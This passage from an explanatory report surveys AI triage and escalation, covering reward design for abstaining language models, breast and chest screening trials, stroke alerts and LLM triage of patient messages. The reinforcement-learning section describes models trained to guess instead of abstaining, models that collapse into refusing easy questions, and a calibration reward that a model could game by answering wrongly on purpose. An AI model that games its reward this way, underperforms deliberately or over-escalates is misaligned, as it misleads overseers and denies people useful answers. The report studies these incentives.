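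凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, adds that most complaints to British councils have become ten times as long, according to an association of local government lawyers. The longest known complaint was about 200 pages. But the growth is uneven, as Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak. These figures show a heavier workload but don't show that anyone set out to overwhelm the reviewers.

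Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if submissions grow at a compound rate and review capacity grows by a fixed amount, reviewers eventually fall behind. Suppose escalations start at 1,000 a month and grow by 5% a month, while capacity starts at 1,500 and grows by 50. Reviewers then fall behind in month 18. Doubling the initial capacity delays this to month 32, but halving the growth rate of escalations delays it to month 62.

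*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes attaching a cost to each submission beyond an ordinary limit and tying it to the sender's identity. Some British bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates instead. All these measures can also deter people with genuine claims, especially complicated ones. To notice a surge in submissions early, an institution must track the number of escalations as well as their share of all cases, because the share stays constant if clear and ambiguous cases grow at the same pace. Counting submissions per sender would catch one prolific filer but not a thousand people using the same chatbot.

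### Staff who have to meet a target

Employees may have their own reasons to change the sorting. Suppose a manager in the earlier cost example has to reach 90% coverage. The manager can do this by lowering the threshold just enough to close the 90%-confidence group, but that costs the institution an extra 2,000. A target for few errors in the clear bin would instead encourage managers to escalate more cases, since that is the easiest way to meet it.

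Front-line staff usually can't change the threshold, but they may control the model's inputs. A loan officer paid per loan, for example, has a reason to keep editing an applicant's data until the label changes. A log of edits and threshold changes would show repeated attempts, and auditors could check the cases whose label changed after an edit. But the log alone can't show whether an edit was an honest correction, or whether someone inflated a figure before first entering it.

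### Models trained on the wrong reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-\lambda$ and an escalation scores $r$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores better on average than escalating when

$$p > \frac{\lambda + r}{1 + \lambda}.$$

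If a correct answer scores 1 and wrong answers and escalations both score 0, guessing has a higher expected score than escalating whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If errors instead score -1, answering has the higher expected score only above a confidence threshold of 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) notes. *TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining, $r$, that varies with the difficulty of the question, but the threshold is still 50%. Raising it to 91% with $r = 0$ requires a penalty of about 10 for an error.

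In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on math problems. They rewarded only correct answers, so declining to answer, the equivalent of escalating, counted as failure. This training cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 2% of a set of unanswerable math problems.

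When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the figure was 90%. The model's accuracy on grade-school math was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. The change had little effect on the smallest model, which declined only 1% of the unanswerable math problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for identifying the missing information, which would be more useful to a reviewer than a bare refusal.

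Too high a reward for abstaining has the opposite effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions, with a penalty of 1 for errors and various rewards for answering "I don't know". The table compares how often each model gave that answer on about 100 test questions.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
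|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite got 46.8% of the questions right before training, so answering everything would have scored slightly below zero on average. Abstaining every time scored 0.3. Qwen3 abstained more selectively and, at the highest reward, was right on about 82% of the questions it still answered. The same reward can therefore produce a usable ambiguous bin in one model and lead another to send every case to a reviewer.

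Training can also go wrong when the reward is sensible. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On a separate set of easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. Yet when the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

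The explanation lies in how the training adjusts the model. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers and $v$ the internal value that determines it. The expected score changes with $v$ at the rate

$$a(1-a)\,[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda].$$

Easy and hard questions partly share the internal settings behind $v$, so losses on the hard ones also lower $a$ for the easy ones. Once $a$ is close to zero, the factor $a(1-a)$ is too, so training barely corrects the mistake. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model near its original behavior, but the penalty's effect contains the same factor and also shrinks. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so training appears to be succeeding.

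When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model recovered. All the models came from one family and answered short factual questions, so other systems may behave differently.

A common training shortcut can also change the threshold. It scores several attempts at the same question and rescales the scores by their spread. If only one attempt gives an answer and the rest abstain, the rescaling cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4.5 then acts like a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold from the intended 82% to 50%.

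The proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. The institution applies a threshold to $c$ only when it uses the system. The model's reward for reporting $c$ is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of being right. Under this rule alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%. Adding a reward of more than 1 for correct answers removes this incentive. This method raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

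*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lets the model abstain during training but lowers the reward for abstaining when the model does so too often and raises it when the model does so too rarely.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend measuring a model's escalation behavior before deployment. To detect over-escalation, the institution can have the model answer the cases it escalated and compare those answers with the reviewers' verdicts. If the model was nearly always right, it is escalating too much. Detecting under-escalation requires random audits or test cases with information deliberately removed, and such test cases cover only the kinds of gaps their designers thought of.

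## Cancer screening: a randomised trial and national programmes

Breast screening has produced some of the largest clinical studies of AI triage. Women who come for a mammogram have no reason to deceive the system, so these studies show what triage can do without that problem. In most of them, however, a radiologist still looked at every image.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the examinations that need only one reading. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

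In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In that small group, the AI's label made recall the default, although a radiologist could overrule it.

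| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its criterion, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

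AI support produced a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published rates, combined with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, followed by about 82 and 93 interval cancers. AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterward. The remaining extra detections may include cancers that the next screening round would have caught in time, and some that would never have caused harm.

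Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, according to the counts in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The trial removed the second reader from most examinations and showed radiologists the AI's marks on the riskier images, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

MASAI also can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk examinations, because one radiologist still read each of them and had a chance to find a cancer that the software had scored low. The trial tested a way of allocating reviewers, not using AI alone to rule out cancer. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

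### How radiologists chose their cases in PRAIM

In PRAIM, the German study, the software tagged examinations as normal, left them unclassified or held an alert in reserve. The median reading times were 16, 30 and 99 seconds respectively. These times don't show how much time the AI saved, because Eisemann and colleagues could measure them only in the AI group, and normal mammograms are probably quicker to read with or without a tag. Sossavi and colleagues describe PRAIM as cutting reading time by 43%, from 67 to 39 seconds, but 67 seconds is the average for examinations without the normal tag and 39 seconds is the average for those with it.

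Radiologists often disagreed with the alert. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to qualify for an alert. Radiologists called 2,233 of these unsuspicious and so saw the alert, which they accepted in 1,077 cases and rejected in 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knows yet how many rejected alerts were correct, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

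PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because consensus conferences were easier when everyone used the same viewer, and because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This moved suspicious cases into the comparison group and made AI-supported reading appear to find fewer cancers than it did.

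Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis. They estimated the probability $e$ that an examination would be read with AI, given its radiologists and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each examination in the AI group by $1-e$ and each one in the comparison group by $e$. This method gives the most influence to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

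For example, suppose two radiologists use AI for 90% of examinations tagged normal and 30% of the others. There are 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 1,000 others, all 20 cancers are among the others, and AI has no effect on detection. The AI group then has 6 cancers in 1,200 examinations, or 5 per 1,000. The comparison group has 14 in 800, or 17.5 per 1,000. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of examinations and the same rate, 14 per 1,000.

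The adjustment changes PRAIM's results considerably. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%. The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3).

As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, which suggests that the method works, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so some bias may remain.

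More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. PRAIM has no data on interval cancers yet, so it can't show how many of these diagnoses helped the women who received them.

### Leaving the normal examinations unread

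In the simulation where nobody reads the examinations tagged normal, most of the gain in detection remained and recalls fell by 15%. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal. Under this rule-out approach, 1,885 of them would have avoided a needless recall, but cancer would have been missed in the other 20.

The true number of cancers in the AI group's normal-tagged examinations is hard to determine, because the 20 are only those that radiologists found, and the tag may have influenced how hard they looked. Of the 45 cancers that PRAIM's radiologists found in examinations tagged normal, 25 were in the comparison group, which had far fewer such examinations (107,164 against 154,891). At the comparison group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 in the AI group instead of 20. But the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized.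 Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags, which would be unexpected if they had simply paid less attention.

Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed come to light only later, and rule-out is not to blame for them. Radiologists with fewer images to read might also find cancers they would otherwise have missed. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* separates these effects. Among $n$ examinations that the AI closes, let $a$ be the cancers that radiologists would have found and $b$ the cancers they would have missed too. Let $h$ be the cancers that radiologists normally miss among the remaining examinations, and $q$ the share of those they would now find. The three measures of harm are

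$$\text{gross} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{net} = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad \text{adjusted} = \frac{a-qh}{n}.$$

The framework's authors applied these to 114,229 American mammograms, using a risk model called Mirai and assuming for illustration that $q$ is 30%.

| Cancers | AI closes 36% of examinations | AI closes 75% of examinations |
|---|---|---|
| In the closed examinations | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, found by radiologists in normal practice | 30 | 141 |
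| Missed by radiologists in the remaining examinations | 129 | 66 |
| Additional misses if $q$ is 30% | None | 121 |

Nobody knows the real value of $q$, but with this model, the losses exceed any possible gain once the AI closes more than about 60% of examinations. If it closes 36%, radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they normally miss among the remaining examinations to offset the losses. If it closes 75%, finding all 66 of those cancers would not make up for the 141 lost.

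In Norwegian data, the gross and net measures give very different results. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. They contained 107 (1.8%) of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 625 (34.5%) of the interval cancers. Closing these examinations would have lost the 107 cancers, 12 of which both radiologists had rated as more than slightly suspicious. The 625 interval cancers count toward the gross measure but not the net one, because radiologists had missed them as well. Another 344 interval cancers were among the 3% of examinations with the highest scores, and radiologists alerted to these examinations might have found some of the cancers earlier.

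Once radiologists stop reading the closed examinations, a programme can no longer separate $a$ from $b$. A cancer registry will eventually show which women had cancer, but without a radiologist's reading, the programme can't tell whether a person would have caught it.

The Spanish AITIC trial of 31,301 women avoided this problem. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that every examination went through both standard double reading and an AI strategy. The AI strategy counted low-risk examinations as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall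 rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

AITIC is stronger evidence for rule-out than the PRAIM simulation because the researchers planned the comparison and radiologists actually read the remaining examinations with AI support. But the higher detection rate is a net figure, the extra cancers found with AI support minus any missed in the unread examinations. A programme could have the gains without the losses by keeping a reader for the low-risk group. Detection also improved only with ordinary two-dimensional mammography. Detection and recall rates stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

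### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

Most trials can compare only one or two ways of using AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways in the GEMINI study, which covered 10,889 women in the Scottish region of Grampian. All the women had standard double reading while an AI system called Mia ran in the background.

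Only one of the 17 workflows ran live. In it, when the AI suggested a recall and the human readers did not, two or three senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. The review took no more than 30 seconds in 63% of cases.

The other workflows were simulations. In the main one, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a woman needs no recall, and the additional review stays in place. Detection would rise by 10.4%, and the recall rate would stay about the same. The number of readings would fall by 31% if one person did each additional review, or by 19% if three people did.

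Dropping the additional review would cut readings by 37% and miss none of the cancers that routine screening found, but it would miss the 11 extra cancers that the review found. In the most labor-saving workflow, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first, including on recalls. This would cut readings by 44% and miss one cancer.

At least one person reads every examination in all 17 workflows, so GEMINI provides no evidence on rule-out. The simulations also assume that the first reader works the same way whether or not a second person will read the examination. A reader who knows that only software will check the decision might become more careful or start to rely on the software.

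GEMINI also shows that a triage system can leave many examinations unassessed. A computer fault kept 4,992 examinations from reaching the AI, and the software excluded another 1,260 as unsuitable. A programme needs enough radiologists to read such examinations as usual, which reduces the real savings. The AI suggested recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same site. Its maker had recommended recalibrating it first, but there was no time. The team also paused changes to the mammography machines during the study, so GEMINI can't show whether the thresholds would still work after an equipment update.

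### What the pooled results combine

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. Workflows they classed as triage detected about as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), and recalls fell by 11%. They conclude that triage consistently halves the workload without compromising detection.

However, their triage group mixes different designs. Two of its five studies simulated rule-out, two simulated a closing design with automatic recalls, and the fifth, an early analysis of MASAI, was the only one that changed how radiologists worked. One of the rule-out simulations dismissed only 19% of examinations.

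The reduction in recalls comes entirely from the four simulations, in which nobody can recall a woman based on an examination that the AI has closed as normal. In MASAI, where radiologists read every examination, recalls were slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The agreement on detection is also less impressive than it looks because, as Sossavi and colleagues explain, researchers in each study chose a threshold to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, which partly accounts for the similar detection rates. Six of the 13 studies in the full analysis counted only cancers found at screening.

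Replacing the second reader with AI halves the initial readings done by people, but the AI and the remaining reader may disagree more often than two people do. In two large simulations from the pooled studies, the number of cases that needed arbitration rose by about 270% and 305%. Kelly and colleagues simulated the same change in British screening and estimated that it would cut reading time by 32%.

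### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Rule-out has gone further with chest X-rays, especially those from routine check-ups, most of which are normal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that closes normal images. On average, the software caught 97.8% of abnormal images. The share of images it closed ranged from 15% to 99.8%. Vasilev and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

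Vasilev also led the largest test under real working conditions, which took place in Moscow. The software closed 54.8% of 575,549 images, and 290 of those (about 1 in 1,100) were abnormal. Costs fell by 43.7% over five months.

The review's figures for this study, a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%, are less trustworthy. A specificity of 100% would mean that all 260,058 images the software passed on were abnormal. That is about 45% of the total, but the review says elsewhere that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays are usually abnormal. The researchers probably classed an image as abnormal whenever the software didn't close it. If only 5% of the images had been abnormal, the software would have missed about 1% of the abnormal images (290) instead of 0.1%.

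In an Indian study in the same review, the software closed 99.8% of about a million images. Only 0.1% of those were abnormal, nearly the same selective risk as in Moscow, but they were a third of all abnormal images (1,011 of 3,033).

Some clinics already use such software. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* says its product ChestLink is certified in Europe to report on chest X-rays without a doctor. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a Kaunas clinic uses it for preventive check-ups so that healthy people can go home quickly. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has also adopted ChestLink. These accounts come from the manufacturer, and while they establish that the product is in use, they don't establish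 how many abnormal images it closes without a doctor's review.

Hospital patients are a harder group because more of them are ill. In a Danish hospital study, AI could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays by itself, with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports. The study's lead author, Plesner, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that hospitals should test this prospectively before using it widely.

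### Which design each study supports

| Evidence | Design | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Ordering: AI chooses between one reader and two | Randomized trial |
| PRAIM as run | Ordering, with an alert | Observational study with statistical adjustment |
| GEMINI | Ordering: AI adds a review or replaces the second reader | Additional review live, the rest simulated |
| AITIC | One-way, rule-out | Prospective comparison in which radiologists also read every examination |
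| PRAIM with normal examinations unread | One-way, rule-out | Simulation |
| Moscow chest X-rays | One-way, rule-out | Use under real working conditions |
| Two studies in the pooled triage group | Closing, with automatic recall | Simulation on past examinations |

Ordering designs have the strongest support, since only MASAI combines random assignment with data on interval cancers. Rule-out looks promising at moderate coverage, but a programme that adopts it would be relying on studies in which radiologists had usually read the images anyway. Automatic recall has the least support, and programmes have little reason to want it, because the most suspicious examinations are so few (1.5% of the total in PRAIM) that reading them adds very little work.

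England started a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. With that many women, researchers could measure differences in interval cancers far more precisely than in MASAI, but they would learn about rule-out only if some mammograms went unread.

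## Urgent care: sorting patients and scans by priority

Mammogram results can usually wait days, but in an emergency a delay of hours or even minutes can do harm. Most AI systems for urgent care are ordering designs that move suspected emergencies up the list. They can under-triage a patient, which means ranking them as less urgent than they are, or over-triage a patient, which means ranking them as more urgent than they are.

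Being last in the queue can amount to a verdict even if a doctor eventually reviews everyone. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish region where doctors treat major strokes with thrombectomy, the removal of the clot through a catheter, only if they can start within 24 hours of the stroke. If a doctor opens the scan too late, the patient loses the treatment even though nobody decided to refuse it.

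### Patients the software ranks too low

Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, two researchers at the Technion in Israel, model a radiology department as two queues. The AI puts each scan in a suspected-positive or a suspected-negative queue, and radiologists read both. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of sick patients the AI recognizes, and $w_p$ and $w_n$ are the average waits in the two queues, the average wait of a sick patient is

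$$\bar{W} = \varepsilon w_p + (1-\varepsilon) w_n.$$

In several of the calculations, 15% of patients are sick, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag 135 who are sick and 85 who are healthy, leaving 15 sick and 765 healthy patients in the other queue.

Suppose flagged patients wait 10 minutes and the others 120. If reading times stay the same, patients would have waited about 96 minutes on average had their scans been read in order of arrival. The average wait for sick patients therefore drops from 96 minutes to 21, but the 15 whom the AI missed wait 24 minutes longer than before. A hospital that monitors only the average would not detect this delay.

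The waiting-time limits that Cai and Zychlinski add to their model apply to the average wait of sick patients, so a 30-minute limit would allow this outcome. A maximum wait for each scan protects the missed patients better. Cai and Zychlinski mention an earlier chest X-ray simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues that included such a maximum. According to *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, the tool in that simulation cut the reporting time for critical findings from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50.

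The model also allows for patients who give up and leave. In one calculation, the AI flags so many healthy people that the best policy assigns every radiologist to the flagged queue. Patients in the other queue then leave with their scans unread.

Reading the unflagged queue first can even be best if the AI misses many sick patients and finding them is valuable enough. With the costs in one of the paper's examples, this is true only when the AI recognizes fewer than about a quarter of sick patients.

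The model is less useful for deciding whether to buy the software. It counts each AI error that a radiologist corrects as a benefit, so a more accurate AI can get a lower score. It also assumes that radiologists correct every error, although an AI's mistake may slow them down.

### Brain hemorrhage and pulmonary embolism

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the median time to detect a brain hemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. The figures come from *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018), for which Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues ran their software for three months at the American hospital group Geisinger. The software moved up only scans ordered as "routine", and the researchers compared these with the scans that stayed routine.

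The 512-minute wait therefore applies to scans that nobody considered urgent, and the 19-minute wait applies only to scans the software flagged. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* adds that the software moved up 60 patients and identified five missed hemorrhages. The study did not record what happened to the patients afterward.

Emergency scans already get quick attention, so triage labels can save less time. A study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a tool from Aidoc on nearly 10,000 head scans, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Scans with a hemorrhage took an average of 147.1 minutes to report without the tool and 149.9 with it, according to Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software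 on the Radiology Worklist*, also found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged emergency scans. Another study, cited in *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, found that the time for emergency reports fell modestly, from 75 minutes to 69.

An early AI result saves time only if somebody acts on it. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study of emergency scans, found that the AI finished about 59 minutes before the radiologist, so the alert could save at most that much time. The AI was also less accurate during night shifts, when a department may have fewer people to catch its mistakes.

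Some hospitals have reported better outcomes after adopting AI software that detects intracranial hemorrhages. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) describes lower mortality, disability and readmission rates at Sheba Medical Center in Tel Aviv in the year after adoption. In a study summarized in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the average hospital stay of hemorrhage patients fell from 10.92 days to 9.62. Both studies compare periods before and after adoption, so other changes in care could explain part of the improvement.

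The largest time savings are for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, when it turns up on a scan ordered for another reason. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a fall in median time to diagnosis among cancer patients from 7,714 minutes (more than five days) to 87 minutes. These scans, like routine head scans, had been a low priority for reading. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* gives a similar figure of 91 minutes but specifies that it covers only clots the AI correctly flagged.

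Radiologists in the cancer study also missed 2.6% of clots instead of 44.8%. A new reading order can't explain a change that large. The flag probably also showed radiologists what to look for, so the software acted as a second reader as well as sorting scans.

### Stroke: what saved the time

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on stroke alerts, from four hospitals in the Houston area. The software looked for a blocked major artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The researchers switched it on at one hospital after another, in random order except that the academic hospital came last. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the procedure started 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival with the software on (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

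The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days was 42% with the software and 32% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mortality fell from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not readily explain such a large drop, and 11 minutes seems unlikely to account for it. Patients treated after the switch had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, but neither difference was significant.

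The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy. It therefore left out anyone whose blockage the software missed and who never got the procedure, so it can't measure the worst harm from under-triage. The hospitals also introduced the alert together with a messaging app and a phone viewer for scans, and any of the three might have saved the time.

Two European studies suggest such additions matter a great deal. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 265 patients before and after two local hospitals in Catalonia began sharing AI results with stroke specialists at a larger center. The time from arrival to the transfer request barely changed (59 minutes before and 61 after), but thrombectomy started about 31 minutes sooner.

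The researchers had hoped the AI would let doctors skip CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels. Instead, the local hospitals performed the scan on 81% of patients, up from 28%, and the larger center then had to repeat fewer scans. Disability after 90 days was the same.

Karlsson and colleagues studied 970 thrombectomy patients in the Swedish region. After the region introduced the software Brainomix 360 Stroke, the median time from first scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35, mostly because patients who came through smaller hospitals got faster care. Clinical outcomes did not differ significantly. The software can flag candidates for thrombectomy, but the region didn't use that feature, so the gain did not depend on a priority label. Doctors got automatic maps of blood flow and could see the images on their phones wherever the patient was.

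Results from England look more impressive. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, an observational study by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, evaluated AI stroke imaging software. According to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), the study covered 71,017 patients at 26 hospitals, where the thrombectomy rate rose from 2.3% to 4.6%. Patients whose scans the AI processed were also more likely to leave the hospital in good condition.

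*NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that the thrombectomy rate also rose at hospitals without the software, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had risen at the same pace, it would have reached about 3.7%, which leaves less than one percentage point attributable to the AI. Two of the authors, Woodhead and Harston, listed the software's manufacturer as an affiliation in an earlier article by the same group, *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*.

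### Faster reports, same wait for treatment

Moving urgent patients up one queue helps little if they then join a longer one. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 93,326 chest X-rays ordered by family doctors in England. AI findings were available throughout, but the software moved suspicious X-rays up the list only on randomly chosen days.

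On those days, the median time to a report was 34 hours instead of 47, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer got their diagnosis after 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and treatment did not start sooner. The AI changed only when the report arrived. In an earlier English study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and also changed the next step by sending patients straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

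The trial also suggests how much a wrong "normal" can delay diagnosis. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days for the 450 cancers where both the radiologist and the AI had found something abnormal on the X-ray, and 106 days for the 53 that only the AI had flagged. Checking such disagreements might therefore help more than reordering the list, but it would be a lot of work because the AI and the radiologist disagreed on about 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed most of these disagreements and found something that needed action in roughly a quarter.

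### Patient messages

Messages from patients are harder to sort than scans because they often leave out how long a symptom has lasted or how severe it is. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six language models on 300 messages from a medical advice website. For each message, the models chose between self-care, a routine visit, a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Two researchers who were not clinicians decided the correct labels.

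The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 out of 1 on macro-F1 after seeing 12 examples. Macro-F1 measures how well a model finds the messages that belong under each label without applying the label wrongly, averaged over the four labels. These models were small by late 2026 standards, so stronger ones may do better.

Zhou and Li call under-triage severe when the label is at least two levels too low. The four leading models made no severe errors, but Haiku labeled only 17 of the 26 emergencies correctly and put the other 9 in the group for review within 24 to 48 hours. The emergency label was meant for problems such as severe chest pain and stroke-like symptoms, for which a day's delay can be disastrous. With only 26 emergencies, zero severe errors is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

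The researchers then simulated a triage workflow with two models. If both chose the same label, the system accepted it. Otherwise, a person decided. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, 43% of messages went to a person, and the agreed label was right for only 56% of the rest. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but when two models agreed on review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

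This pair nevertheless had the highest macro-F1 for the whole workflow, 0.708. Zhou and Li warn that the score assumes reviewers get every escalated message right. The workflow would label 75% of messages correctly if reviewers made no mistakes, and about 66% if they were right four times out of five. Even 66% may be optimistic, since the escalated messages are probably the harder ones.

Zhou and Li suggest that a future system might automatically accept agreed self-care labels, with audits, and leave urgent and emergency labels to people. This one-way, rule-out design would save the most work, but a sick person wrongly told to stay home would not be in any queue.

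### How caution can overload a department

GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed on about 75 wrong labels, most of them too cautious. GPT-4o-mini ranked only 16 of all 300 messages too low, so at least about 59 of the shared errors were over-triage.

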